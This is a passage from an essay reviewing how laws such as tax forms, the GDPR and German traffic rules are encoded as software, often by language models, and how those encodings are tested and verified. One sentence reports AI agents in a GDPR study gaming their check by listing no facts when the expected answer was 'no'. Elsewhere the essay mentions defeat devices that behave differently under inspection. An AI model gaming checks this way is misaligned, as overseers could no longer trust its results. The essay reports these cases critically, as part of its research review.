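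Knight and Leveson could tell which programs had failed because their specification determined the right answers. With a statute, a court can reject a reading that all the coders share. Witt and colleagues point out that Australian courts can rule only on an actual dispute about somebody's right, duty or liability. Coders therefore cannot ask a court in advance whether their reading is correct, and a suitable case may not come up for years.

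If two encodings give different answers in the same case, either one of them contains a mistake or the law leaves the case open. Disagreement is easier to use than agreement because it gives the reviewer a specific question to take to a lawyer. Comparing answers also avoids the problem that produced the zero in the copyright experiment, because it works however the coders name and arrange their rules.

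The coders do have to agree on a shared list of terms for describing the facts, so that their programs can be run on the same case. Comparing the programs cannot expose a mistake in that list. For example, an Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was "research" and whether it was "study". If the coders had all agreed to use a single term, "research or study", and described it in a way that fits only study, every program would exclude a researcher who was not studying, and comparing their results would not reveal the error.

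Independent encoding is also slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* repeats an informal estimate that a proficient coder encodes four or five pages of legal text a day. At that rate, each coder would need roughly three to four working weeks for the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act, so few projects would have time for several independent encodings unless machines wrote some of them.

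## Language models as encoders, and how their encodings are tested

Language models write encodings much faster than a coder who manages four or five pages a day. Machine translation of ordinary text into a formal language is called autoformalization. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, October 2026) used it to turn US federal and state tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The paper notes that Direct File took the US government more than two years and $16 million.

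The harder problem is checking whether the code is right. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that no automated system can confirm with high certainty that a translation is correct, even in mathematics, where researchers have done most of their work on autoformalization. Researchers therefore test the encodings, and the tests vary widely in which errors they can find.

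### Generate, run, compare and repair

A tax form consists of numbered lines, which Han and colleagues call cells. The taxpayer fills in some cells, and the form's instructions explain how to calculate the others. The system works in four steps:

1. A conventional program reads the form, and the system creates an empty function for each cell.
2. A language model reads the instructions and writes the code for each calculated cell.
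3. The system runs the code on completed tax returns and compares every cell with the expected value.
4. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites the function for that cell, and the system runs the returns again.

The loop ends when every cell matches, or after 20 rounds. The returns used for repair came from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, with at most two examples per form. The final test used returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a benchmark written by human experts at the software company Column Tax. The researchers did not give the model these returns while it was writing or repairing the code.

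GPT-6 got 38 percent of the 2025 returns entirely right when it calculated them without writing a program, and 66 percent when it could search the web. When it translated the forms into a program in one pass, the program got 95 percent right, and 100 percent after repair.

The two groups of scores seem to come from different numbers of returns. The scores without a program are all multiples of 2 percent, which fits 50 returns, and those with a program are multiples of 2.5 percent, which fits 40. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. With web search, GPT-6 would have got 33 of 50 returns right. Even if all 33 were among the 40, it would have scored 82.5 percent on those, still well below 95 percent.

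The case for repairing one cell at a time is weaker. Han and colleagues compared it with ordinary self-debugging, in which the model receives its program's results on the repair returns and revises the program freely. The table gives the percentage of test returns that were entirely correct.

| Model and tax year | One pass | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, 2025 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
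| GPT-6, 2024 | 100.0 | 86.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5, 2025 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.5, 2024 | 29.4 | 72.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2024 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2025 | 55.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3, 2025 | 62.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |

Self-debugging did better for three of these five models in 2025, but neither method was consistently better across the two years. GPT-5.5's poor result for 2024 came mainly from one cell, the line of Form 1040 that calculates the refund. The repaired program got 91.4 percent of cells right, but the error in that line made every return with a refund incorrect.

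Repair and testing were also not quite separate. The prompt for repairing a cell includes a note that the reference code rounds to whole dollars only for TaxCalcBench returns. This gives the model one of the test's conventions, though no tax rule, and may have raised the scores a little.

### How much of the program the tests reach

One cell in the generated program limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For an unmarried taxpayer in 2025, the limit is $40,000, reduced by 30 percent of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000:

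Limit = max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, Income − 500,000))

A taxpayer with an income of $80,000 has a limit of $40,000. At $550,000 the limit is $25,000. At $700,000 the reduction would make the limit negative, so the $10,000 floor applies. If the model left out the reduction, a test return with an income of $80,000 would still give the correct limit.

Programmers measure this weakness by coverage. Cell coverage is the share of cells that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of paths, such as "income above $500,000" and "income not above $500,000", that at least one test takes. For 2024, the repair returns ran 94.6 percent of the cells but took only 44.0 percent of the branches. The 51 test returns ran 98.6 percent of the cells and took 73.1 percent of the branches, and the figures for 2025 are similar. A program can therefore score 100 percent on the test returns even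 if they leave more than a quarter of its branches untested. Han and colleagues accept that agreement on a finite set of returns does not establish agreement for every taxpayer.

Coverage also doesn't reveal rules that the program omits. If the model never wrote the reduction, the program has no branch for it, and tests could still reach full coverage.

The deduction cell contains a smaller fault of this kind. According to a comment beside the code, the reduction depends on modified adjusted gross income, which adds back certain foreign earnings that the taxpayer has excluded, but the code uses ordinary adjusted gross income as an approximation. For a taxpayer with an adjusted gross income of $500,000 and another $100,000 of excluded foreign pay, the correct limit is $40,000 − 0.30 × $100,000 = $10,000, but the code appears to allow $40,000. Only a return from a high earner with excluded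 foreign pay would reveal the error.

### Comparison with a reference program

A test oracle is an independent source of correct answers. A completed tax return is an oracle for one taxpayer's case. A second program that performs the same calculation can serve as an oracle for every case, and Lean can be used to prove that two functions always agree.

Han and colleagues chose 50 cells at random from the code that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. For each one, they had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, either prove that the function equalled its counterpart in a reference program or find an input on which the two differed. It proved 43 equal and found differences in seven. The researchers traced six of the differences to errors by Opus 5.5 and the seventh to an error in the reference program, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

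At least one of the model's errors came from the format of the input file rather than a misreading of tax law. On the Virginia form, the code looked for the spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the label in the input file ended with a colon. The code found no date, so it never counted a spouse born in 1956 as over 65.

Six of the 50 functions, or 12 percent, were wrong, whereas Opus 5.5's repaired programs had calculated about 98 percent of cells correctly on the test returns. The two figures measure different things, and 50 cells is a small sample, but errors in rarely used branches would produce this kind of gap.

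If the reference program is wrong, a program proved equal to it is wrong in the same way. If Opus 5.5 had also written $400,000, the proof would have succeeded. The other answer keys in the study depend on programs too. Column Tax verified the TaxCalcBench returns with its own tax software. The repair returns came from OpenTaxSolver, which once misapplied the eligibility rules for the earned income tax credit, according to *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025).

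### Why tax forms are the easy case

Han and colleagues chose forms because they are closer to software than any other legal text. The tax authority has already interpreted the statute and turned it into arithmetic that ordinary taxpayers can follow. It issues a consolidated version of the forms each year, so the model does not have to piece the rules together from amendments. Completed returns supply the right value for every intermediate step. But as with Direct File, a program that reproduces the forms perfectly also reproduces any misreading of the statute they contain.

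For most other laws, someone has to write the reference answers first. *DeonticBench* (2026) does this with 6,232 tasks that supply statutes, facts and executable Prolog programs, but those programs are themselves encodings.

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models encode complaint-handling rules from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, then compared the results with an expert encoding of 52 rules. In the best run overall, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the Code wrote 45 rules, of which 36 matched the experts'. That is 80 percent of the rules it wrote and 69 percent of the experts' 52.

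GPT-4o is an old model, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the error rates. Cross-references caused particular trouble. For example, one provision lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e). The models introduced a term for "has complied with clause (c)", but their rules for clause (c) never made that term true, so this route could never apply. The models also used different terms for the same thing in different provisions. They had several terms for a complaint that the supplier can resolve within 15 days, where the experts used one, and a reasoning program treats each term as a separate fact.

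Some of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the expert encoding used to grade them. The Code requires a supplier to explain its priorities to customers who are dissatisfied with the time limits and to those who ask for urgent treatment. The expert encoding omitted the second group, so models that included it lost marks. Horner and colleagues point out that every encoding, including an expert's, is an interpretation that only a court could make authoritative.

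### The GDPR study

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contains far more open terms and competing interests than a tax form. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to encode the regulation and check the results. One agent wrote a story that raised a legal question, along with a list of facts and a set of rules for answering the question. Four other agents scored the story, the form of the rules, the logic and the legal accuracy, and the first agent revised its work until the average score passed 70 out of 100.

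Averaging the scores is a weak safeguard, because a sample with full marks from three of the checkers and zero for legal accuracy would score 75 and pass. 400 samples passed. Six human reviewers selected 120 of the clearest and sorted them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert then reviewed their work. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many were bad, so the study shows what kinds of error the AI checkers missed but not how common they were.

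The agents did well when a right depended on a short list of explicit conditions. Article 20 lets people take their data to another service if they request it, the data concern them, and the processing is automatic and based on consent or a contract. In one story, a fitness app refuses to transfer a subscriber's data to a competitor. The encoding produced the correct result, that she had the right despite the refusal.

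Other provisions went wrong in ways that left the logic intact:

- **Narrow exceptions.** A manufacturer's occupational health provider may lawfully process workers' medical data, and the manufacturer's personnel department wants to see their anxiety scores. The encoding treated the health programme as a single actor, so it extended the provider's exception to the employer.
- **Procedural checks.** Another encoding of Article 20 made proof of identity a condition of the right. A company may check who is asking before it sends the data, but an unfinished check only delays the transfer. Under the encoding, the right did not exist.
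- **Absolute rights.** Some encodings weighed a person's right against other interests where the law allows no weighing. The GDPR's right to stop direct marketing is an example of a right that works this way.
- **Omissions.** Some duties are broken by doing nothing, and the agents tended to leave the missing act out of their list of facts.

The encodings ran without errors, and the AI checkers had approved them. Nguyen and colleagues trace most of the failures to the choice of terms, such as using one term for "the programme" instead of one for each organisation. The agents also sometimes cheated. If the expected answer was "no", the agent that extracted the facts might list none, so the program could not prove anything and returned "no".

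### Translating there and back

Several methods are designed to test encodings without an answer key. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model encode a rule, translate the encoding back into English, and then encode that translation. They used a solver, Z3, to look for a situation in which the two encodings differ. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. If no such situation exists, the two encodings are equivalent.

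The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas. On the first attempt, the two encodings agreed for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they disagreed, the model judged which of the three translations was wrong and redid it, up to three times. This raised agreement to between 79 and 86 percent.

Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights unless it is on the other side of a divided road, and the first encoding leaves out the exception. An accurate translation of that encoding back into English would leave it out too. The second encoding, made from that translation, would then match the first, and the solver would find them equivalent.

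Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an omission shared by both encodings. It can also miss other errors in the first encoding, because the second and third translations start from that encoding and never use the statute. If both translations are accurate, they reproduce the first encoding, including any errors, so an error in the first translation cannot cause a disagreement by itself.

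A pass may still be some evidence of a faithful encoding, because a rule that is hard to translate the second time was probably hard the first time. One of the researchers checked 25 encodings without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the rule, compared with eight of the 11 that had failed. The encodings that passed were faithful more often, but the sample is tiny, and most of the failures were false alarms.

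The higher agreement after repair is even weaker evidence. When Claude worked on the traffic rules, about three quarters of its repairs began with the English version or the second encoding and left the first encoding, the one people would use, unchanged.

Comparing the original rule with the English translation of the code is more useful, because a lawyer who cannot program can do it. Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model make this comparison as a rough extra check. It classified about 16 percent of the rules that had passed the solver as unrelated to their translations or in contradiction with them, though the model also tends to misjudge legal wording.

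### Relations between cases

Metamorphic testing checks whether two of a program's answers relate as they should, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct value of either. Under US tax law, blind people get a larger standard deduction, so a blind taxpayer should never owe more than a sighted one whose circumstances are otherwise the same. If the program calculates a higher tax for the blind taxpayer, it has a bug. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues compare this to the principle that courts should decide like cases alike.

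Someone has to state the relation correctly, which is itself a small act of encoding. In the paper's text, the blind taxpayer must owe no more than the other, but the formula requires them to owe strictly less. A tester who used the formula would report a bug in a correct program whenever neither taxpayer owed anything.

Simple relations can also be too weak to catch an error. In the paper's example, a single person pays 10 percent on the first $11,600 of income and 12 percent on income above that, up to $47,150. The tax on $20,000 is $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12 percent on everything gives $2,400, yet it satisfies the relation that a higher income never means less tax.

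Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare rates of increase. On an extra $1,000 of income, someone who earns $10,000 should owe $100 more in tax and someone who earns $20,000 should owe $120 more, but the faulty program adds $120 for both. Their printed formula would not catch this fault, because it compares two rates within the same bracket, where the correct and faulty programs both apply 12 percent. Another of their tests would catch it, because it uses incomes on both sides of a bracket boundary.

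A relation also misses errors that affect both people equally. If the program used last year's standard deduction for everyone, both bills would be wrong, but the blind taxpayer would still owe less than the sighted one.

In the paper's experiments, a team of AI agents that included a metamorphic tester passed 45 percent of tests in the worst case, using a small model, GPT-4o-mini. Larger models working alone passed 9 to 15 percent. Current models have long surpassed all of these, so the figures are better evidence for the value of testing than for what a model can encode today.

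### Test cases generated from the code

Testers can also have a program search for unusual cases, as the tool in *CUTECat* does for encodings in Catala. In the paper's simplified tax law, the rate is 20 percent, but households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10 percent and households with three or more children pay 15 percent.

The tool starts with a household that has no income and no children, and records which conditions were true and which were false. It then reverses the last condition and uses a solver to find a household that meets the new set of conditions. The solver finds one with no income and three children. Both exceptions apply to this household, and the law does not rank them, so Catala reports a conflict. The tool continues until it has tried every feasible path, which takes four households in this example.

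On an encoding of the French housing benefit, the tool generated 186,390 cases in less than seven hours. To test the tool, the researchers introduced 20 faults into the program, for instance by deleting or duplicating an exception, and the tool found them all. But all of these faults made the program stop, because it had either two answers or none. Many other faults, such as the wrongly ranked exceptions in the section 121 example, produce a wrong amount instead. The tool will often generate a case that shows such a fault, but somebody has to notice that the amount is wrong. The tool also doesn't fully support calculations with dates, which many benefit claims depend on.

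The limit on the deduction for state and local taxes shows how the methods differ. Each row of the table introduces one fault.

| Fault | Completed returns | Round trip | Relation between cases | Generated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code omits the reduction above $500,000 | Found if a return has a high enough income | Missed if the later translations are accurate | Found by a relation requiring the limit to fall above $500,000 | Missed, since the code has no such branch |
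| The code adds the 30 percent instead of subtracting it | Found if a return has a high enough income | Missed if the later translations are accurate | Found by the same relation | Case generated, but a person must see that the amount is wrong |
| Two limits apply to one taxpayer, with no ranking | Found if a return meets both conditions | Missed if the later translations are accurate | Found if a tested pair includes such a taxpayer | Found as a conflict |
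| The form misstates the statute | Missed if the experts relied on the form | Missed | Missed unless the relation comes from the statute | Case generated, but a person must compare it with the statute |

The last column depends heavily on people. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each of the 186,390 housing cases would need about eight working years. The tool makes the work a little easier by using round numbers where possible, such as an income of $11,000 instead of $10,000.01. Some cases were also impossible, such as those that placed a household from an overseas territory in a housing zone that seems to include no overseas territories.

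One of the cases exposed a real conflict. The benefit has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single room, and both apply to a tenant who shares a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand while encoding the law and asked the public authorities which rule should prevail. They thought the case was unlikely to arise and gave no interpretation.

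## Connecting real events to the terms of the code

The test cases for tax and benefit programs contain facts that someone has already classified, such as that a taxpayer is blind or that a tenant shares a flat. An encoding needs its facts in this form. It can calculate what follows from "blind", but a person or another program must first decide whether the taxpayer counts as blind.

Tax offices rely on taxpayers, employers and banks to match most events to the code's terms. A self-driving car has to do this itself, many times a second, from camera and radar readings.

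### German motorway rules in temporal logic

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) encodes rules for driving on German motorways. The researchers drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (an international treaty), court decisions and advice from lawyers. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language, which lawyers could check, before writing it as a formula.

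Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment", and O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". Slightly simplified, the rule on following distance is:

G(SameLane ∧ Ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] StartsCutIn → SafeDistance)

The car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. The exception gives the car time to drop back. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) encodes rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, a simpler system that cannot express a duration such as those three seconds.

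Each term in the formula is a yes-or-no test on measured values. For example, a vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the car's own lane and points towards it. For other tests, the coders had to choose numbers. A driver may pass slower traffic on the right in congestion, but only at a slightly higher speed. Maierhofer and colleagues define congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at no more than 10 km/h, and "slightly higher" as less than 20 km/h faster.

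### How close is too close

The German regulation normally requires a driver to stay far enough back to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. BGN, a German workplace accident insurer, calls this wording rather unspecific. A coder can get a distance in metres by calculating where each vehicle would stop.

Let *v* be the speed of the following car, *t* its reaction time and *a* its deceleration under full braking. The car travels *vt* before it starts to brake and *v*²/2*a* while braking. If the leading car has speed *u* and deceleration *b*, it travels *u*²/2*b* before it stops. The gap must cover the difference:

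*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *u*²/2*b*

If both cars are travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) and brake equally hard, the two braking distances cancel and only *vt* remains. The safe distance is then 0.3 × 36.1 = 10.8 metres for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and 36.1 metres for a reaction time of one second.

Maierhofer and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. They also assume that the leading car brakes slightly harder than the following car, at 10.5 m/s² against 10.0, which raises the safe distance to 13.9 metres.

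German courts expect a much larger gap. According to Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal reference article, the regulation gives no exact distance for cars, so courts use half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 65 metres at 130 km/h. Some courts have held that the gap on a fast road must be at least the distance covered in 1.5 seconds, which is 54.2 metres at that speed. The national schedule of fines, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* (2013), last amended in August 2026, imposes its heavier penalties when the gap is less than half of the half-speedometer distance, or 32.5 metres at 130 km/h.

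| Reaction time | Own braking | Leading car's braking | Formula's safe distance | Standard German penalty for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 10.8 m | €240 and a two-month driving ban |
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 13.9 m | €160 and a one-month driving ban |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 27.1 m | €75 |
| 1.0 s | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 36.1 m | €35, if the court requires a larger gap |

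Every row uses the same formula, and the arithmetic is exact. An engineer could prove that a car always keeps the first row's distance, but a human driver who kept that distance would be banned from driving for two months.

A manufacturer could reply that the regulation requires only that the car be able to stop in time, and that a car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can. This reading of the text is reasonable, but relying on it would be legally risky because the penalties for following too closely depend on speed and distance, not on reaction time.

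Encoding the schedule of fines instead would create a different problem, because its thresholds ignore the speed of the car in front. Suppose a car doing 130 km/h comes up behind one doing 100. With the values Maierhofer and colleagues use, the faster car needs a gap of 39.3 metres. At 35 metres it would avoid the heavier penalties but might not be able to stop in time.

### Testing the formulas on human drivers

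Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone footage of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds. Only 62.92 percent of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 77.92 percent kept to the speed limit, and 36.56 percent obeyed every rule tested.

The study had no legal verdicts on the recorded driving, so these figures do not show how well the formulas match the law. A low score could mean that many people drive illegally or that a formula is too strict. The rules on stopping, on turning and reversing, and on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles had perfect scores, and nobody broke them in the recordings. Their formulas therefore raised no false alarms, but the recordings could not show whether they would catch a real offence.

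*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a 2022 follow-up by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, has a similar difficulty. About 90 percent of vehicles at two recorded intersections satisfied the formula for stop signs. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, and an if-then formula counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The share must have been lower among drivers who did face a stop sign. Many of them rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it.

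The stop-sign formula also requires the car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. The wording the paper quotes for the sign requires drivers to stop and give way but sets no minimum time. A driver who stops completely for two seconds, looks both ways and moves off breaks the formula but probably not the law.

The encoding has no terms for pedestrians, cyclists or signals from police officers. A car that follows the formulas will therefore stay stopped at a red light even if an officer waves traffic through.

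### Facts that a moving car has to predict

Some terms are easier to apply to a recording than while driving. One motorway rule forbids a car to move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from the access ramp. The formula tests "about to join" by checking whether that vehicle is on the main carriageway at some later moment. A program with the whole recording can check the later moments, but a moving car has to predict what the other driver will do. If it predicts wrongly, it may break the rule even though its software applied the formula to the facts it had.

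*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, accordingly treats prediction as one of the places where legal rules enter a car's software. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with an earlier step, identifying the laws that apply to the scene in front of the car. Its system matches what the car perceives to a learned classification of traffic scenes and retrieves the provisions for the matching scene. The paper warns that language models easily invent provisions when they have to search through many scenes and laws. A car that mistakes a motorway exit for an ordinary junction would apply the wrong rules, however well they were encoded.

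Other recent work is about choosing the car's next action. *SanDRA* (2025) checks a language model's driving decisions with reachability analysis, which calculates all the positions a vehicle could reach. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks the rules so that a car that cannot satisfy all of them gives up the least important first. Both methods depend on correct information about the surrounding traffic.

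### Intent, knowledge, consent and care

Even perfect sensors would leave some legal terms undecided. The German penalties for following too closely are set for negligent drivers. If a driver does it on purpose, any fine above €55 doubles, so the €240 fine in the table becomes €480. A recording of the two cars could look the same in both cases.

Many laws contain terms like this. A false statement is usually fraud only if the speaker knew it was false. Consent has to come from another person, and a record that a customer clicked "I agree" is only evidence that she gave it, since her child may have clicked or someone may have pressured her. Deciding whether someone took reasonable care requires judgement even when nobody disputes the facts, so coders often leave it as an input term.

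Courts cannot observe a human driver's thoughts, so they infer intent from what the driver did and said. It is unclear whether an AI agent has any intent to infer. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to avoid actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. This test works well for breaking into a computer without permission. It works less well for a false statement, because whether the statement is illegal depends on what the imagined human knew, and someone must decide which of the agent's internal states count as knowing.

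Another approach, which O'Keefe and colleagues regard as complementary to theirs, would make developers, deployers or users liable for an agent's wrongs, much as employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. A victim would have a person or company to sue. But an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, so in a fraud case the victim would still have to prove that the agent had the required knowledge, or some substitute for it. The law could instead hold the company liable whatever the agent knew, but that would be a new rule and not an encoding of the existing one.

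### Questioning a car about a crash

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) proposes a functional substitute for intent, under which an agent acted purposely if the facts show that its behaviour was consistent with acting purposely. The paper leaves open whether a machine can have intentions in any deeper sense, and points out that courts also reconstruct a person's intent after the fact.

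In their simulated crash, a self-driving car without the right of way enters an intersection because the other car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The researchers had trained three versions of the self-driving car, all of which drive into the intersection here:

- The standard car received rewards for speed and heavy penalties for crashing.
- The impatient car received rewards only for speed.
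- The pathological car received large rewards for crashing.

An investigator who looked only at the crash could not tell the cars apart. The standard and pathological cars could even produce the same explanation, that going straight on seemed unlikely to cause a crash. The researchers therefore built a tool called soid, which works out what the car would have done if the situation had been different.

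The tool first translates the car's program into a logical formula, Π. The investigator takes the recorded facts, *F*, such as the other car's position and turn signal, and describes a range of alternatives, φ. To find out whether the car would always have shown some behaviour β, such as moving off, a solver checks whether this formula holds for every alternative in the range:

(φ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ Π) → β

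If the formula fails, the solver produces a specific situation in which the car would have behaved differently. The solver covers every value in the range, whereas a test drive would cover only one. The answers separated the three cars:

| Car | Could a different turn signal have kept it still? | Could a different signal and position of the other car have kept it still? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes |
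| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The impatient car always moved, whatever the other car was doing. The pathological car ignored the signal but sometimes waited when the other car was elsewhere, which is consistent with waiting for a chance to crash. The waiting alone would not prove a hostile purpose, since the standard car also waited in some positions. To tell the cars apart, the investigator has to think of the right questions and needs the answers about both the signal and the other car's position. Judson and colleagues leave the final judgement about blame to the investigator.

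The researchers knew the right labels because they had set the rewards, so the experiment is a fair test of whether such questions can reveal a difference in purpose. But it involved only three small agents in a toy environment. Questions about the turn signal took about eight seconds each, and adding a range of positions raised that to between two and five minutes. The tool also assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input. Language-model agents are far larger, and developers often run them with some randomness, so this method would not work on them in its present form.

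Judson and colleagues assume that the program and log their tool analyses match what ran on the road. A program's owner could hand over a different program or an altered log, so their statement that "while the human can lie, the car cannot" is true only of the program they analyse. They suggest secure logging and cryptographic checks to support the assumption, and mention the risk of a "defeat device", software that behaves differently under inspection.

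The log also records only what the car perceived. It helps a court judge what information the car acted on, such as a right-turn signal it detected, but the court needs other evidence to establish whether the signal was actually on.

### When nobody can show what happened

A court has to decide a case even if the evidence is incomplete, so the law assigns a burden of proof, which determines who loses when a fact remains unproven. The law also sets how convincing the proof must be. Suppose a judge thinks it 70 percent likely that a driver was following too closely. In an American court, that is normally enough for the injured person to win damages but not for a criminal conviction. Both rulings can be correct, and the acquittal doesn't require the judge to find that the driver kept a safe distance.

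An encoding with one true-or-false term, TooClose, cannot represent a case where the evidence doesn't show whether the term is true. It needs a third value for "not shown" and a rule for what follows from that value. The rule may differ between a claim for damages and a prosecution. The British Nationality Act's provision on abandoned babies raised the same problem.

Measurement errors can also leave a fact unproven. When German police estimate a driver's speed by following in a car with an uncalibrated speedometer, courts generally deduct 20 percent in good visibility, so that any error favours the driver. A reading of 140 km/h then counts as 112, and the driver goes unpunished if the limit is 120, although she was quite possibly speeding.

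An engineer who wants to guarantee compliance has to allow for measurement error in the opposite direction from a prosecutor. Suppose a car is doing 130 km/h and its radar measures a gap of 34 metres, accurate to within 3 metres. The true gap is between 31 and 37 metres, and the threshold for the heavier fines is 32.5 metres, so the reading doesn't establish whether the car was too close. The program that issues fines should treat the case as no violation, while the program that drives the car should treat it as a possible violation and drop back. If the two programs use the same encoding, they therefore need different defaults for unproven facts.

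The motorway encoding allows for stationary vehicles beyond the range of the car's sensors. Another rule limits the car's speed so that it can stop within that range, which was 200 metres in the tests. The intersection encoding is less cautious and assumes an unobstructed view, though a parked lorry could easily block it.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must judge cases "despite a lack of evidence", and that automated cars can follow exact rules because they record the scene precisely. Better records would settle many disputes about distances and speeds. But the rules are also imprecise because a safe distance depends on the weather, the road and the vehicle.

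The manufacturer is also likely to hold the records. A missing log helps the manufacturer if an injured person has to prove that the car was too close, but putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer gives it a strong reason to keep reliable logs. Legislatures and courts should decide who bears that burden, but a coder can decide it by accident when choosing a default for missing data. An agency can do the same by filling gaps in people's records with estimates, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did by averaging their incomes.

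## What a proof of compliance proves

A proof is about mathematical objects, so an engineer cannot prove directly that a car or a tax office obeys the law, even if every fact reaches the program correctly. The engineer has to describe the system mathematically, write the law's requirements as a formula, and prove that the formula follows from the description.

### From the theorem to the legal conclusion

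Let *M* be the model, the mathematical description of how the system behaves. Let *A* be the assumptions, for instance that a speed sensor is accurate to within 2 km/h, and let φ be the specification. The theorem then has this form:

*M* ∧ *A* → φ

It means that φ holds for any system that behaves as *M* describes, as long as *A* is true. To conclude that the real system acts lawfully, someone also has to establish three things outside the theorem:

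- Everything the real system can do is something that *M* allows.
- The assumptions in *A* are true wherever the system runs.
- Any conduct that satisfies φ is lawful.

These conditions allow the model to include behaviour that the real system never shows, and the formula to be stricter than the law. For example, a car that provably stays below 45 km/h also obeys a limit of 50 km/h. But the formula for a program that calculates tax has to match the law exactly, because a bill that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low.

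The specification gap is the difference between what φ requires and what the law requires. A proof cannot reveal this gap because the statute does not appear in the theorem.

### What has to be trusted

| Part of the argument | Example of a fault | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the proof | A step does not follow | The kernel that checks the steps |
| Definitions and axioms | A term named "income" leaves out some income | Whoever wrote them |
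| Model | The model omits an emergency override | The person or program that translated the system |
| Running software | The compiler introduces a bug | The compiler, the runtime and the hardware |
| Assumptions | Rain makes the sensor less accurate than the engineer assumed | The measurements behind them |
| Formula | The formula differs from the statute | Whoever read the law |

Only the first row concerns the proof itself. The Ethereum Foundation publishes a similar list alongside proofs about SP1, a system for showing that a computation ran correctly. According to that list, readers must trust the tools that translated the code into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms or hypotheses they depend on.

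Faults do occur in these other parts. The blogger kirancodes describes bugs affecting lean-zip, a file-compression library with proofs in Lean. One was in the module that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved any theorems. The module read a size from an untrusted file and reserved that much memory without checking it. Another bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A gate for AI agents would also rely on the runtime if it ran as a compiled Lean program.

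A formal model can look professional and still be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for matching the real program. A formal model of a tax office could fail in the same way if it described the procedure in the office's manual but the office's computers did something else.

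Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend translating the code with a conventional program, ideally one that has been proved correct, as the core of the Catala compiler has. An easier check is to run the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which system they have proved. A claim such as "the program's cap on the deduction never falls below $10,000" is more modest than "the program is verified to comply with tax law", and a reader can check whether it is the claim that matters.

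### The cap on state and local taxes

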